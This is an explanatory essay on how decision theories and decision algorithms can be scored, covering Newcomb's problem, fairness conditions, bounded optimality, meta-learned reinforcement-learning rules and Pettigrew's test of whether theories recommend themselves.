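The weights matter too, as the farmer's choice shows. Suppose one algorithm always waits a week and another always harvests now for a certain 60. If 70 per cent of the test weeks are dry, waiting averages 73 and scores higher. If only half are dry, waiting averages 55 and harvesting now scores higher. The ranking changes at about 56 per cent. Anyone setting the test therefore has to decide how common dry weeks should be. The farmer's prior was supposed to answer that same question, so the weights in the score are effectively a prior.

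Giving simpler environments more weight, as AIXI does, doesn't avoid the choice, because each universal Turing machine gives a different prior of this kind, as Dai had already pointed out. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality (2015)* shows that, without further assumptions about the machine, nobody can guarantee that AIXI will succeed even in some quite restricted classes of problem.

### Scoring Newcomb's problem

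Performance on even a single problem can reasonably be scored in two ways. Suppose 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers face Newcomb's problem, and the predictor is right about exactly 99 per cent of each group.

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box full | 990 people, 1,000,000 dollars each | 10 people, 1,001,000 dollars each |
| Opaque box empty | 10 people, nothing | 990 people, 1,000 dollars each |
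| Average over everyone | 990,000 dollars | 11,000 dollars |

Supporters of EDT can point out that one-boxers earn far more on average. Supporters of CDT can point out that among people whose opaque boxes had the same contents, two-boxers earn 1,000 dollars more, whether the box was full or empty. The second comparison is defensible because the contents of the box are already fixed when anyone chooses. Similarly, a doctor comparing two treatments wouldn't give one of them credit for having healthier patients to begin with.

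So each camp can use the same 2,000 people to show that its own theory performs better. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the division between the theories to much the same choice. Maximising expected utility gives EDT if the states in a decision problem have to be probabilistically independent of the acts, and CDT if they have to be causally independent.

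Caspar Oesterheld, who works on decision theory and AI, says that there is no agreed metric for comparing decision theories, even on a particular problem, and that finding one may be "decision theory-complete". He borrows the phrase loosely from computer science, where a complete problem is as hard as any other in its class. He thinks settling on a metric is probably as hard as settling on a decision theory, and that it is fairly easy to get from plausible metrics to plausible theories and back.

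This is only a conjecture, but Newcomb's problem supports it well. Scores are still useful even if it is true. Everyone scores the farmer's choice the same way once they agree about the weather, and Harris's norm would fail on any score anyone is likely to propose. Performance can rule out an algorithm that loses on every reasonable metric, but it can't rank CDT and EDT, because people who disagree about the theories will also disagree about the metric.

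It is also not obvious whose winnings to count. Suppose a perfect predictor lets every two-boxer play but only one in every 10,000 one-boxers. Among the people who play, one-boxers get $1,000,000 and two-boxers get $1,000. But the average over everyone the predictor considered is $100 for one-boxers and $1,000 for two-boxers.

### Four readings of "winning"

People who favour one-boxing often say that rational agents should win. Critics of this slogan have considered four readings of "winning" and think that none of them gives much guidance on choosing an algorithm.

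Winning might mean avoiding dominated strategies, plans that are certain to turn out worse than some alternative. Suppose the farmer gives a dry week a probability of 0.8 and a storm a probability of 0.3, although exactly one of them will happen. A bookmaker could charge the farmer 80 for a ticket that pays 100 in a dry week and 30 for one that pays 100 in a storm. The farmer spends 110 and gets back 100 whatever the weather. This is a good reason to have probabilities that add up to one, but it doesn't determine what they should be. If their probabilities add up to one, the farmer who started with a storm probability of 0.3 and the neighbour who started with 0.05 are equally safe from the bookmaker.

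Arguments of this kind show only that a sensible person will behave as if maximising expected utility for some prior and some utility function, not that the person has to reason that way. For example, people who represent their beliefs by a set of probabilities can use a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The rule usually permits several plans, and people who follow any one of them also avoid a sure loss.

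Winning might instead mean doing well in the long run. Researchers who study repeated choices often measure regret, which is how much less an algorithm earned than the best fixed strategy would have. For some algorithms, they can prove that the average regret per round approaches zero even in the worst case. But an algorithm could act foolishly for its first million rounds and still have that property. The proofs also assume that the agent can keep trying, so they don't cover an agent whose first mistake is irreversible. Finally, the agent has to see how each choice turned out, and anyone who cares about the very distant future will never see most of the relevant results.

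A related difficulty is that AIXI generally learns the value of only the actions it takes. If an agent's prior wrongly implies that opening a door leads to disaster, the agent won't open it and may never discover the error.

A third possibility is to use whatever has worked in the past. A person's first impressions may have been a good guide to other people's characters, but that is little reason to pick shares by first impression. Relying on a track record requires some reason to think that whatever produced the earlier successes will also operate in the new case. If the only reason is that such extrapolations have usually worked before, that is another appeal to a track record, and the regress of justification starts again.

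Finally, people sometimes say a decision rule performs badly when they mean it gives an answer they find unacceptable. Some philosophers reject a view about uncertainty because it implies that a kind person might as well fund a charity that spreads malaria as one that prevents it. The critics reply that if acts are good or bad because of their consequences, it is odd to assess a rule by whether it recommends particular acts. I think this objection is weaker than the others.

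An unacceptable verdict can be a sign that the rule gives the consequences the wrong weight. But anyone who treats this as evidence against the rule is relying on a judgement about a particular case, and the score was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

The critics conclude that people also need principles that don't refer to performance, such as preferring simpler hypotheses or giving equal weight to symmetrical possibilities. They accept these principles because they find them compelling on reflection, which is the kind of unformalised judgement Dai expected people to need.

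Some readers replied that nobody holds the view under attack. One said he didn't know anyone who thinks that avoiding dominated strategies settles what to do. This reply is probably right about dominated strategies, since even enthusiasts for dominance arguments expect the prior to come from somewhere else, but it is less convincing about winning in general. In another discussion, a supporter of one-boxing rejected Oesterheld's claim, arguing that the utilities in a problem already measure performance clearly. He proposed to refute EDT by having 1,000 people play a suitable game and seeing who did best.

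### Decision theory as an experiment

Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) defends scoring decision theories by their results much more carefully. It compares decision theorists to pharmaceutical researchers, who invent treatments and then find out how well they work. Decision theorists have to use thought experiments, but they can still ask how a result depends on whatever the experimenter varies.

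He takes some of his motivation from the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if their answers match. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either answer, and players who choose at random will match half the time. In practice, a large majority say "heads", so players match considerably more often. Schelling thought that if a rule works best, it is rational, even if nobody can derive it from axioms.

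Greene's main idea is that the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about what the experiment should vary. An experimenter who varies the act, and holds fixed everything the act doesn't cause, will find that taking both boxes pays better. One who varies the agent's whole decision theory will find that taking one box pays better, because the predictor responds to the kind of agent it faces. An evidential experimenter also varies the act, but holds fixed only what the act gives no evidence about.

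These experiments come apart further in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent sees what is in both boxes before choosing.

| What varies | What stays fixed | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Whatever the act doesn't cause | Two boxes | Two boxes | Smoke |
| The act | Whatever the act is no evidence about | One box | Two boxes | Don't smoke (disputed) |
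| The decision theory | Whatever the theory doesn't cause | One box | One box | Smoke |

Greene prefers to vary the theory. CDT followers and EDT followers both tend to end up poor in the transparent problem, so EDT's success in the ordinary version doesn't generalise. Varying the theory also gives the popular verdict on smoking without appealing to intuition about that case, because neither the agent's act nor their theory affects the lesion.

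Greene argues that if people have the same goals, abilities, luck and accurate beliefs, it would be odd for the more rational ones to do worse. Defenders of causal decision theory (CDT) sometimes answer that the predictor in Newcomb's problem is rewarding irrationality. Greene points out that the predictor rewards anyone it expects to one-box, whatever their reasons, and that a predictor that paid people for being irrational would present a different problem.

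This is a serious argument, and it explains why many intelligent people favour one-boxing without being mistaken about causes. But it depends on the premise that rationality shouldn't be a hindrance, which a defender of CDT can reject. On their view, rational people sometimes do worse because somebody has arranged to pay irrational people more. We can't tell from the experiment which variable matters for rationality.

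The result also depends on when the experiment starts. Giving an agent a one-boxing theory before the prediction will probably earn it $1 million, but doing so afterwards costs it $1,000. Greene starts the experiment when the agent can adopt a theory. He examines several success-first theories, finds none of them entirely satisfactory, and suspects that no theory does best in every suitable experiment. If he is right, even people who accept his whole method will need to decide how much weight to give each experiment.

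### Which problems are fair?

One can easily invent a problem in which a given decision theory does badly. A demon could kill everyone who follows CDT, for example, but few people would count that against CDT. Greene compares this case to a flu trial in which somebody poisons all the patients who receive the real treatment, so that the placebo looks better.

He therefore restricts the score to what he calls theory-extensional problems, in which the rewards and punishments don't essentially refer to the agent's decision theory. This excludes the demon's problem but keeps Newcomb's, because Newcomb's predictor considers only which boxes the agent will take.

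A demon could get round the restriction. Suppose a landlord charges an extra 500 dollars to any tenant he expects to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He never asks which theory they follow, but every follower of CDT has to pay. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have a stricter condition that would exclude this case. They call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in that very problem. But their condition also excludes many ordinary situations. An employer may hire someone because of how they behaved in a different situation, and a good reputation is one of the main benefits of being reliable.

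Yudkowsky and Soares use the condition to defend functional decision theory (FDT), a later relative of timeless decision theory. An agent following FDT asks what would happen if FDT recommended each option. They argue that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in all fair problems. Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, disputes this in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He says that defenders of CDT won't accept Newcomb's problem as fair, because the outcome depends partly on what is already in the box, which the agent can't control. In his view, FDT does best across fair problems only if one defines "depends" in a special way that suits FDT.

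He gives a case of his own in which followers of FDT do worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He also has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might never have been born, and he would rather exist unhappily than not exist. So by FDT he should have children, although a follower of CDT in his position would not, and would have a better life. Greene would leave this case out, because nothing the man adopts now could have affected his own birth. That seems reasonable, but it relies on a view about which consequences should be attributed to an algorithm, and FDT's defenders don't share that view.

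Problems can also misrepresent what the agent can do. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* describes someone who has fallen off the Empire State Building and is passing the fifth floor. "Floating Decision Theory" recommends floating gently to the ground. Floating would be better than falling, but that doesn't count in the theory's favour, because the person can't float.

Which decision algorithm performs best can depend on when we start counting outcomes. Suppose a blackmailer who is very good at predicting people demands one dollar to keep a ruinous secret. Schwarz says the victim should obviously pay, since not being blackmailed is no longer an option. Defenders of functional decision theory (FDT) reply that people who would refuse receive fewer threats. Paying does better if we count only from when the threat arrives, but refusing may well do better if we start earlier.

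Schwarz accepts that an engineer could sensibly ask which rule would earn an agent the most over its lifetime. But the answer may be to change the agent's utility function rather than its decision theory. Suppose two clones are arrested and each can confess or stay silent. If both confess, they get five years each, and if both stay silent, they get one year each. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Selfish clones who follow CDT both confess. If each cares as much about the other's sentence as about her own, CDT tells them both to stay silent, and they serve one year each. The engineer therefore can't tell from the years served whether to change the clones' decision theory or their utility function.

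### The best program for a particular machine

An engineer has less need for a fairness condition. If demons who punish followers of FDT are common where the machine will operate, the engineer should account for them, whether or not they are fair. In 1995, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian made this practical question precise. They called a program bounded optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same class of environments.

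Let M be the machine, L(M) the set of programs it can run, E the class of environments with their probabilities, and U the utility function. The best program is then

l* = argmax V(l, M, E, U), with l ranging over L(M),

where V is the expected utility of running program l on machine M in E. The program doesn't have to find the best act every time, or work out how long to think. If it thinks for too long, it will miss opportunities, and V will be lower.

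One of their examples is a machine that sorts letters by postcode. Suppose a letter arrives every four seconds. A quick program reads a postcode in one second and is right 80 per cent of the time, and a careful one takes six seconds and is right 99 per cent of the time. The careful program never finishes before the next letter arrives, so the quick one is better. On a machine that runs twice as fast, the careful program needs three seconds and becomes the better choice.

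Finding the exact optimum is usually very hard, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a weaker property. A program is asymptotically bounded optimal if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as the best program on the original machine in all sufficiently complex environments. The constant must be the same for all of these environments.

They used this idea to deal with unknown deadlines. If an engineer can write a good program for any known deadline, the machine can run the versions for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on in turn, keeping the latest finished answer. Whenever somebody interrupts it, the last version to finish had a deadline longer than a quarter of the elapsed time. A machine four times as fast will therefore do about as well as one whose designer knew the deadline.

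Bounded optimality is a good answer to the regress about how much computation to use in deciding. Once the machine M, the environments E and the utility function U are fixed, whether a program is boundedly optimal is a mathematical question, however the program was found. The definition compares programs rather than acts, as Greene recommends. It therefore also favours one-boxing in Newcomb's problem if a predictor will inspect the program, for the same reason that the engineer convinced of CDT had for installing a one-boxing program. But the designer still has to supply E and U, and a designer with the wrong prior over environments could prove that a program is optimal and still find that it fails in practice.

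### A learning rule selected by score

Machines can now carry out this kind of selection on a large scale. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error, and an update rule determines how it changes after each experience. People have traditionally written these rules by hand. In *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind describe how they got a machine to find one instead, in work published in *Nature*.

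They represented the update rule as a neural network, which they call the meta-network. Its settings were random at first, so the rule was useless. They then used it to train a large population of agents, each in its own environment. Every agent produced a policy, meaning its tendencies to act, and some extra predictions whose meaning nobody had specified in advance. The meta-network supplied targets for both, and the agents adjusted their outputs towards them. The system estimated how well the agents were doing and calculated how to change the meta-network so that they would do better. After many repetitions, the researchers froze the rule and used it to train new agents.

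Researchers found a rule called Disco57 using 57 Atari games and tested it on two other collections of environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those collections to the training set, which produced a stronger rule, Disco103, and tested both rules on further games, including NetHack and Sokoban. The discovered rules matched or beat the best existing methods on several difficult benchmarks, and training on more varied environments produced better rules. According to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), the search for Disco103 used 2,048 specialised processor cores for 60 hours.

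This is impressive evidence that a score can replace a lot of human judgement about how to design a learning algorithm, but people still chose the score. The games' designers decided what earned points, and the DeepMind team decided which games to include and how to turn the agents' rewards into changes to the rule.

Gaspard tried to replace the human-designed games with ones whose dynamics and rewards came from randomly generated neural networks. After training on 16 of these, his rule did better than its untrained version in all 26 games he tested, including six that people had designed. It still did worse than DQN, a standard hand-written algorithm, in most of the 26. The random games also still depended on human choices. Gaspard designed the family of networks, decided that half the reward would depend on agreeing with a randomly drawn strategy, and kept only games in which a version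 of DQN could beat simple patterns of action.

The choice of problems can reverse a ranking, as another DeepMind project shows. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, had a language model repeatedly rewrite programs for solving games such as simplified poker. They scored each program by exploitability, the average amount that players could gain by switching to their best reply, and used four hand-picked training games to select the best one. The winning program had the lowest exploitability in 15 of the 18 games they tried. When they reduced it to its essential parts, its exploitability became roughly six times as high in the training games but about a quarter lower in the new ones.

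To get these figures, the researchers left out the best and worst quarters of the results and averaged the rest. In a companion project, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) also had to put games with different points systems on one scale. They measured each program's gain over a standard program as a share of the largest gain possible. For the final tournaments, they used ranking methods that can handle cycles, in which one program beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first.

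Measured performance also depends on what the experimenter holds constant. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) trained agents with Disco103 alongside partners that were also learning. In a short navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.066, but the agent became slightly worse at working with the partner it started with. When they paired the trained agent with the untrained version of its partner, it scored 0.119 less than the untrained agent had with that partner.

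All of these scores measure how well an algorithm learns or plays games. Nobody tested Disco103 on choosing between learning rules, and its Atari results don't indicate whether it would pick itself.

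## Decision theories that recommend themselves

Choosing a decision theory is itself a decision, so a person can apply any decision theory to it. In *On choosing how to choose*, Richard Pettigrew (2023) calls a theory self-recommending if it permits its own use and self-undermining if it rules itself out. He argues that no self-undermining theory can be correct, but he doesn't claim that every self-recommending theory is correct. A theory that permits every option in every problem also permits its own use, and nobody should accept it.

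The test is attractive because it needs no neutral metric. Supporters of CDT and EDT disagree about how to score Newcomb's problem, but this test judges each theory by its own standard. If a theory fails, its supporters can't object that it was judged by a rival's standard.

### Two arguments for the test

Pettigrew's first argument starts from a familiar kind of objection to decision theories. Maximin is the rule that an agent should choose the option whose worst outcome is best. Suppose someone who follows it can have either 1 unit of utility for certain or a bet worth 3 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. They take the certain 1. They then choose between another certain 1 and a bet worth 3 if it stays dry tomorrow and nothing if it rains, and they take the certain 1 again. They end up with 2, although taking both bets would have given them 3 whatever the weather.

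Pettigrew thinks this shows less than people suppose, because it concerns only one pair of choices, and a theory that does badly there may make up for it elsewhere. To find out whether maximin does, we have to weigh its good results in some situations against its bad results in others. That is a job for a decision theory, but using expected utility would beg the question against maximin. He therefore weighs each theory's results by that theory's own rule.

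The second argument is more direct:

- Suppose that a self-undermining theory is correct, so that it forbids all and only the irrational options.
- One of the options it forbids is using that theory.
- It is therefore irrational to use the correct theory of rationality.
- But that can't be irrational, so the theory isn't correct after all.

Pettigrew is considering ideal agents, so he rejects the objection to the last step that the correct theory could be too demanding. A sensible person would use something quicker if it took a week to work out what the theory requires. But Pettigrew stipulates that anyone who uses a theory will pick an option it permits, so the theories that fail would fail even if they took no effort to use and nobody misapplied them.

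This answers the objection, but it also limits what an engineer can learn from the test. A real machine needs time to calculate, so the best program for it might follow a theory that fails Pettigrew's test or not follow one that passes.

The last step also needs another restriction, because the argument is convincing only when choosing a theory affects nothing except which options the person goes on to pick. CDT forbids its own installation in a machine that Newcomb's predictor will inspect, but this needn't embarrass its supporters, because installing CDT there also affects the prediction. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes CDT as "not self-recommending" in such cases, where others predict the choice. The next section covers them.

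### Choosing a theory as a decision problem

To run the test, Pettigrew has to describe the choice between theories as a decision problem with options, states and values. His example of an ordinary choice is a patient who has one of two illnesses and can take one of two medicines. The patient gives the first illness a probability of 0.4.

| | Illness 1 (0.4) | Illness 2 (0.6) | Expected utility | Worst outcome |
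|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine 1 | 9 | 3 | 5.4 | 3 |
| Medicine 2 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 |

Expected utility theory selects the second medicine and maximin selects the first. If the patient has the first illness, using maximin is worth 9 and using expected utility theory is worth 0, while if the patient has the second illness, maximin is worth 3 and expected utility theory 10. So anyone who knows which problem will arise and which state the world is in can tell how much using each theory is worth.

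Usually the person doesn't know either of those things. Pettigrew builds what he calls the meta decision problem as follows.

1. The options are decision theories, each combined with whatever probabilities or attitudes to risk it needs.
2. Each state specifies which ordinary problem D the person will face, which ordinary state s the world is in, and which option the person will pick if a theory permits more than one.
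3. The value of a theory in such a state is the utility, in s, of the option it leads the person to pick from D.
4. The person keeps the probabilities P they already had for the ordinary states and adds a probability distribution μ over the problems they might face. They treat the problem, the state and the way they break ties as independent of one another.

It is now fairly easy to prove that expected utility theory recommends itself. Write T(D) for the option that theory T selects from D. The expected utility of using T is

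Σ P(s) × [average over D of U(T(D), s)],

where the sum is over the ordinary states and μ supplies the weights for the average. Because the problem is independent of the state, one can take the two averages in the other order and get the same number:

average over D of [Σ P(s) × U(T(D), s)].

The expression in the second pair of brackets is the expected utility of the option T selects from D. Expected utility theory always selects an option that maximises this, so no other theory can do better in any single problem, or therefore on average. Ties make no difference, since tied options have the same expected utility. The proof works for any P and any μ.

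*Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, 2025) is a much revised version of the work, published in *Theory and Decision*. It proves that expected utility theory is also quite strict, meaning that the theory rules out any way of choosing that has a positive chance, according to μ, of picking an option with less than the maximum expected utility. The paper also relaxes one of the independence assumptions to allow for cases where the problem a person faces is evidence about the state of the world. For example, a bookmaker may offer a generous price because she knows the horse is lame. Expected utility theory still recommends itself in these cases if the person takes account of that evidence before choosing.

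The states must still be independent of the acts. Theorists developed CDT and EDT for cases where they are not, and Pettigrew's draft left open whether these two theories recommend themselves in this sense.

### A bet at an unknown price

A simple bet illustrates the theorem. A ticket pays 1 if some event happens and nothing otherwise. The agent assigns the event probability p and will have one chance to buy the ticket, at a price t. It doesn't yet know t and considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

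An agent that maximises expected utility buys whenever t is below p. Other agents might have a different cut-off, q. At any given price below q, the expected gain from buying is p − t, so the expected gain from the whole policy is the integral of p − t from 0 to q, which is pq − q²/2. Its derivative, p − q, is zero when q = p. The policy that expected utility theory requires is therefore the one it ranks highest. For p = 0.3 the gains are:

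| Cut-off q | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| 0 (never buys) | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 |
| 0.3 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 |
| 0.6 | 0 |
| 1 (always buys) | −0.2 |

An agent with a cut-off of 0.1 misses some good bets, and one with a cut-off of 0.5 accepts some bad ones. Either way, the expected loss compared with the best policy is (p − q)²/2.

Squared error is also a standard way to score weather forecasts, and the two uses are related. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, uses a theorem of the statistician Mark Schervish to show how a person can value a probability by the decisions they might base on it. Different expectations about those decisions produce different scoring rules. For instance, if the seller always charges 0.8, agents with cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.5 do equally well, because neither ever buys. Levinstein concludes that the right measure of accuracy for a person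 depends on the choices they expect to face.

The gains in the table are calculated from the agent's own probability. An agent who thinks the event has a probability of 0.5 would expect to gain 0.125 from a cut-off of 0.5 and only 0.105 from a cut-off of 0.3. Each agent recommends its own policy, so the test can't show which probability is right. A later section discusses how many algorithms can recommend themselves.

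Pettigrew traces the approach to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good showed that people who maximise expected utility, and who will update by Bayes's rule, never expect to lose by looking at free evidence before they choose. For example, without the barometer, the farmer from the first section waits, with an expected utility of 73. If the farmer looks first, there is a 38 per cent chance that the barometer has fallen, in which case the farmer harvests and gets 60. Otherwise the farmer waits, with an expected utility of about 91.3. The expected utility of looking first is therefore 0.38 × 60 + 0.62 × 91.3, or about 79.4.

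The proof of Good's theorem has the same form as the proof that expected utility theory recommends itself. In both, a policy that does as well as possible after each piece of news does as well as possible on average. In 1976 Peter Brown adapted Good's result to defend Bayesian updating itself. Schervish, and later Levinstein, dropped the assumption that the person knows which decision they will face. They compared probabilities under a fixed decision theory, while Pettigrew fixes the probabilities and compares decision theories.

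### Risk-weighted utility

Many people would rather have 1 unit of utility for certain than toss a fair coin for 3 units or nothing, although the toss has an expected utility of 1.5. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory permits this preference. It starts from an option's worst outcome and adds each improvement on it, weighted by a function R of the probability of doing at least that well. With R(x) = x², the coin toss is worth 0 + 0.5² × 3 = 0.75, so the person takes the certain unit. An exponent of 1 gives ordinary expected utility, while higher exponents produce caution and lower ones a taste for risk.

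An agent with R(x) = x² can buy the ticket from the last example for 0.05, and the event has a probability of 0.3. The worst outcome is a loss of 0.05, and winning is better than that by 1. Buying is worth −0.05 + 0.3² × 1 = 0.04, so the agent buys.

Suppose the same agent has to instruct a broker in advance, and there is only a 10 per cent chance that anyone will offer the ticket. If the broker has orders to buy, the agent will lose 0.05 with probability 0.07, win 0.95 with probability 0.03, and otherwise get nothing. These orders are worth −0.05 + 0.93² × 0.05 + 0.03² × 0.95, or about −0.006. Orders never to buy are worth 0, so the agent would tell the broker to refuse a ticket that the agent would buy in person.

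This happens because squaring reduces small probabilities proportionally more than large ones. It cuts a chance of 0.3 by 70 per cent but a chance of 0.03 by 97 per cent. Uncertainty about whether the offer will come thus makes the agent more pessimistic about the ticket, even though it is not evidence about the event.

Pettigrew computed which exponents do better than the agent's own, by the agent's own standard, over a much wider range of problems. He considered every choice between two options in two states, with all four utilities drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and gave the first state a probability of 0.3.

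| Agent's exponent | Exponents that it ranks above its own |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | between 0.5 and 1.1 |
| 0.7 | between 0.7 and 1.03 |
| 1 (expected utility) | none |
| 1.5 | between 1.05 and 1.5 |
| 2 | between 1.2 and 2 |

All of these agents except the one with exponent 1 would rather use a milder version of their own theory. The two risk-seeking agents would also rather use expected utility theory than their own, but the two cautious ones would not. So not every rival to expected utility theory recommends it.

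The range of problems also affects which way an agent wants to change. When the problem is whether to buy the ticket at an unknown price, Pettigrew found that, for several distributions of the price, an agent with exponent 2 would prefer an exponent of 2.1, which would make it more cautious. With a uniform price and p = 0.3, an agent with exponent 2 buys when the price is below 0.09, but it values that policy at about −0.005, so it would rather never buy.

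### A more general argument from the Allais preferences

Pettigrew and colleagues also have an argument that covers a much larger group of theories and doesn't rely on computation. In their example, an investor has an 11 per cent chance of facing a choice between a safe share that pays 1 million pounds and a risky one that pays 5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. If the investor doesn't face this choice, they receive a fallback sum. The investor has to leave instructions with a stockbroker beforehand.

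| Instruction and fallback | 1 per cent | 10 per cent | 89 per cent (no choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, fallback 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Risky, fallback 1 million | 0 | 5 million | 1 million |
| Safe, fallback nothing | 1 million | 1 million | 0 |
| Risky, fallback nothing | 0 | 5 million | 0 |

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais observed that many people prefer the first row to the second but the fourth to the third. Expected utility theory forbids this combination of preferences, because the last column is the same within each pair and so gives no reason to prefer either share. Theorists designed risk-weighted utility and several other theories partly to allow this combination.

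Suppose an investor's theory endorses the Allais preferences. If it also requires the risky share when the investor chooses in person, then it recommends against its own way of choosing when the fallback is 1 million, because it recommends ordering the safe share. If it requires the safe share in person, the same conflict arises when the fallback is nothing. If it treats the two shares as equally good in person, a small bonus on one of them will usually break the tie and create the conflict. The paper extends the argument to any theory that violates independence, roughly the principle that adding the same chance of the same outcome to two options shouldn't reverse a preference between them.

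Facing the shares, the investor must then choose between what their theory requires now and what it would have had them order a day earlier, although they have learnt nothing about the company since. The philosopher David Lewis described a similar fault in 1971. He imagined a consumer magazine that rates a competing magazine a best buy and itself unacceptable, so that its readers could never fully trust it.

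Defenders of these theories could reply that they only meant to cover ordinary choices, but this is hard to reconcile with how they present their theories. The instruction to the stockbroker gives the same sums with the same probabilities as an ordinary lottery, and the theory is supposed to apply to any such lottery. Defenders could instead drop Bayes's rule and, when the investor learns which choice has come up, let the investor's probabilities change in whatever way makes the later choice match the earlier instruction. Pettigrew and colleagues accept that this would work but consider it a serious drawback. A third reply is that a rational person picks a policy at the start and keeps to it. This removes the conflict in how people act, but it requires them to go against their theory's recommendation for the choice in front of them.

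The most promising reply is that the numbers are contrived. Hardly anyone is 11 per cent sure of facing one particular pair of shares and 89 per cent sure of getting a fixed sum. The authors respond with further calculations for risk-weighted utility, using nine probabilities for the first state, exponents from 0.5 to 2 in steps of 0.1 (leaving out 1), and 25 bell-shaped, skewed or flat distributions of the utilities. In every case the agent preferred some way of choosing that conflicted with its own theory. This makes the failure look fairly common, but the authors say they have no general theorem.

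A theory can also pass in a situation where it looks foolish. Pettigrew's (2025) lecture handout *Choosing from a point of view* describes a very cautious agent, with R(x) = x³, who considers a tennis player equally likely to win or lose. The agent turns down a bet that gains 2 pounds if she wins and loses 1 if she doesn't, and then turns down the reverse bet, although accepting both would have guaranteed a profit of 1 pound. But suppose the second bet had been equally likely to repeat the first or reverse it. Accepting everything could then have lost 2 pounds, and the agent values that policy at about −0.69. Refusing everything is worth 0, which is more than any other policy is worth by the agent's standard, so the agent's theory still endorses the policy that missed the profit.

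### Ranges of probability

Some philosophers think that people's beliefs often have no exact probabilities, so they represent a person's beliefs by a set of probabilities, such as all those from 0.2 to 0.4. They then need a decision rule that can use the whole set. Four of the rules that Pettigrew tested matter most here.

- The midpoint rule uses the middle of the range, 0.3 in this example, and maximises expected utility.
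- Gamma-maximin works out each option's lowest expected utility across the range and chooses the option for which this is highest.
- E-admissibility permits an option if it maximises expected utility for at least one probability in the range.
- Maximality rules out an option only if some single alternative has a higher expected utility for every probability in the range.

In the 2023 draft, Pettigrew concluded that only the midpoint rule recommends itself for every range of probabilities. It does so because it is expected utility theory with a particular probability, which is also why supporters of ranges dislike it. Gamma-maximin ranked the midpoint rule above itself for all the ranges he plotted that started at 0, and for the range from 0.1 to 0.3. E-admissibility and maximality ranked the midpoint rule above themselves for all the ranges he plotted that started at 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75.

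The bet with an unknown price shows why. An agent whose probabilities run from 0.2 to 0.4 must buy below 0.2 and refuse above 0.4, but E-admissibility permits either choice in between. If the agent tosses a coin at those prices, its expected gain is 0.3p − 0.05 for any probability p. An agent following the midpoint rule buys at every price below 0.3 and has an expected gain of 0.3p − 0.045, which is 0.005 higher whatever p is. Both agents buy 30 per cent of the time, but the agent that tosses a coin misses some of the cheaper tickets and buys some of the more expensive ones.

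The published paper withdraws part of the earlier conclusion. Instead of tossing a coin, the agent could adopt a cut-off of 0.25 and keep to it at every price, as someone with a probability of exactly 0.25 would. E-admissibility permits each of the resulting choices and the policy as a whole. So E-admissibility and maximality forbid some, but not all, ways of following them. Pettigrew's handout calls this weak self-undermining, and calls a theory strongly self-undermining if it forbids every way of following it.

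Gamma-maximin can fail in the strong sense. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Somebody will draw one ball, and the agent will face one of two choices, each with probability one half.

| Choice | Option | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| First | B | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Second | C | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| Second | D | 0 | 10 | 10 |

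Gamma-maximin requires A in the first choice, since there might be no black balls, and D in the second, since there might be no yellow ones. Whichever colour comes up, this policy gives an average of 5 over the two choices, while the opposite policy, B and C, gives 6. So before learning which choice it will face, a follower of gamma-maximin must prefer a policy that breaks the rule in both cases. Yet gamma-maximin passes in the simple bet, where its follower buys below 0.2 and ranks that cut-off highest. It passes there because the lowest probability is always the worst case for someone who can only buy, whereas the two choices above have opposite worst cases.

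Supporters of E-admissibility can accept its weaker result and say that a person should coordinate their choices. But if the person treats the choice they will face as independent of the state of the world, the theory permits only policies that maximise expected utility for a single probability in the range. Pettigrew and colleagues reasonably ask how this differs from letting people adopt any exact probability that their evidence allows. Insisting on coordination is also odd when the person will face only one of the choices. For maximality, Pettigrew and colleagues get a similar result only if the person has exact probabilities for the problems they might face and is certain not to meet a tie.

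All of this depends on how one values a theory that permits several options. Pettigrew and colleagues value it by the option the person would actually pick, or by an average over the options if the person would pick at random. Crediting the theory instead with the best option it permits in each state would give the highest rating to the theory that permits everything, which is a good reason not to value theories that way.

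### Passing too easily

Maximin passes the test in Pettigrew's main set of problems, but only because it permits the use of every theory, including Harris's rule of always choosing the worst option. The agent might face a problem in which both options are worth 0 in the actual state, and every theory then gets 0. All theories therefore have the same worst outcome, so maximin ranks them equally.

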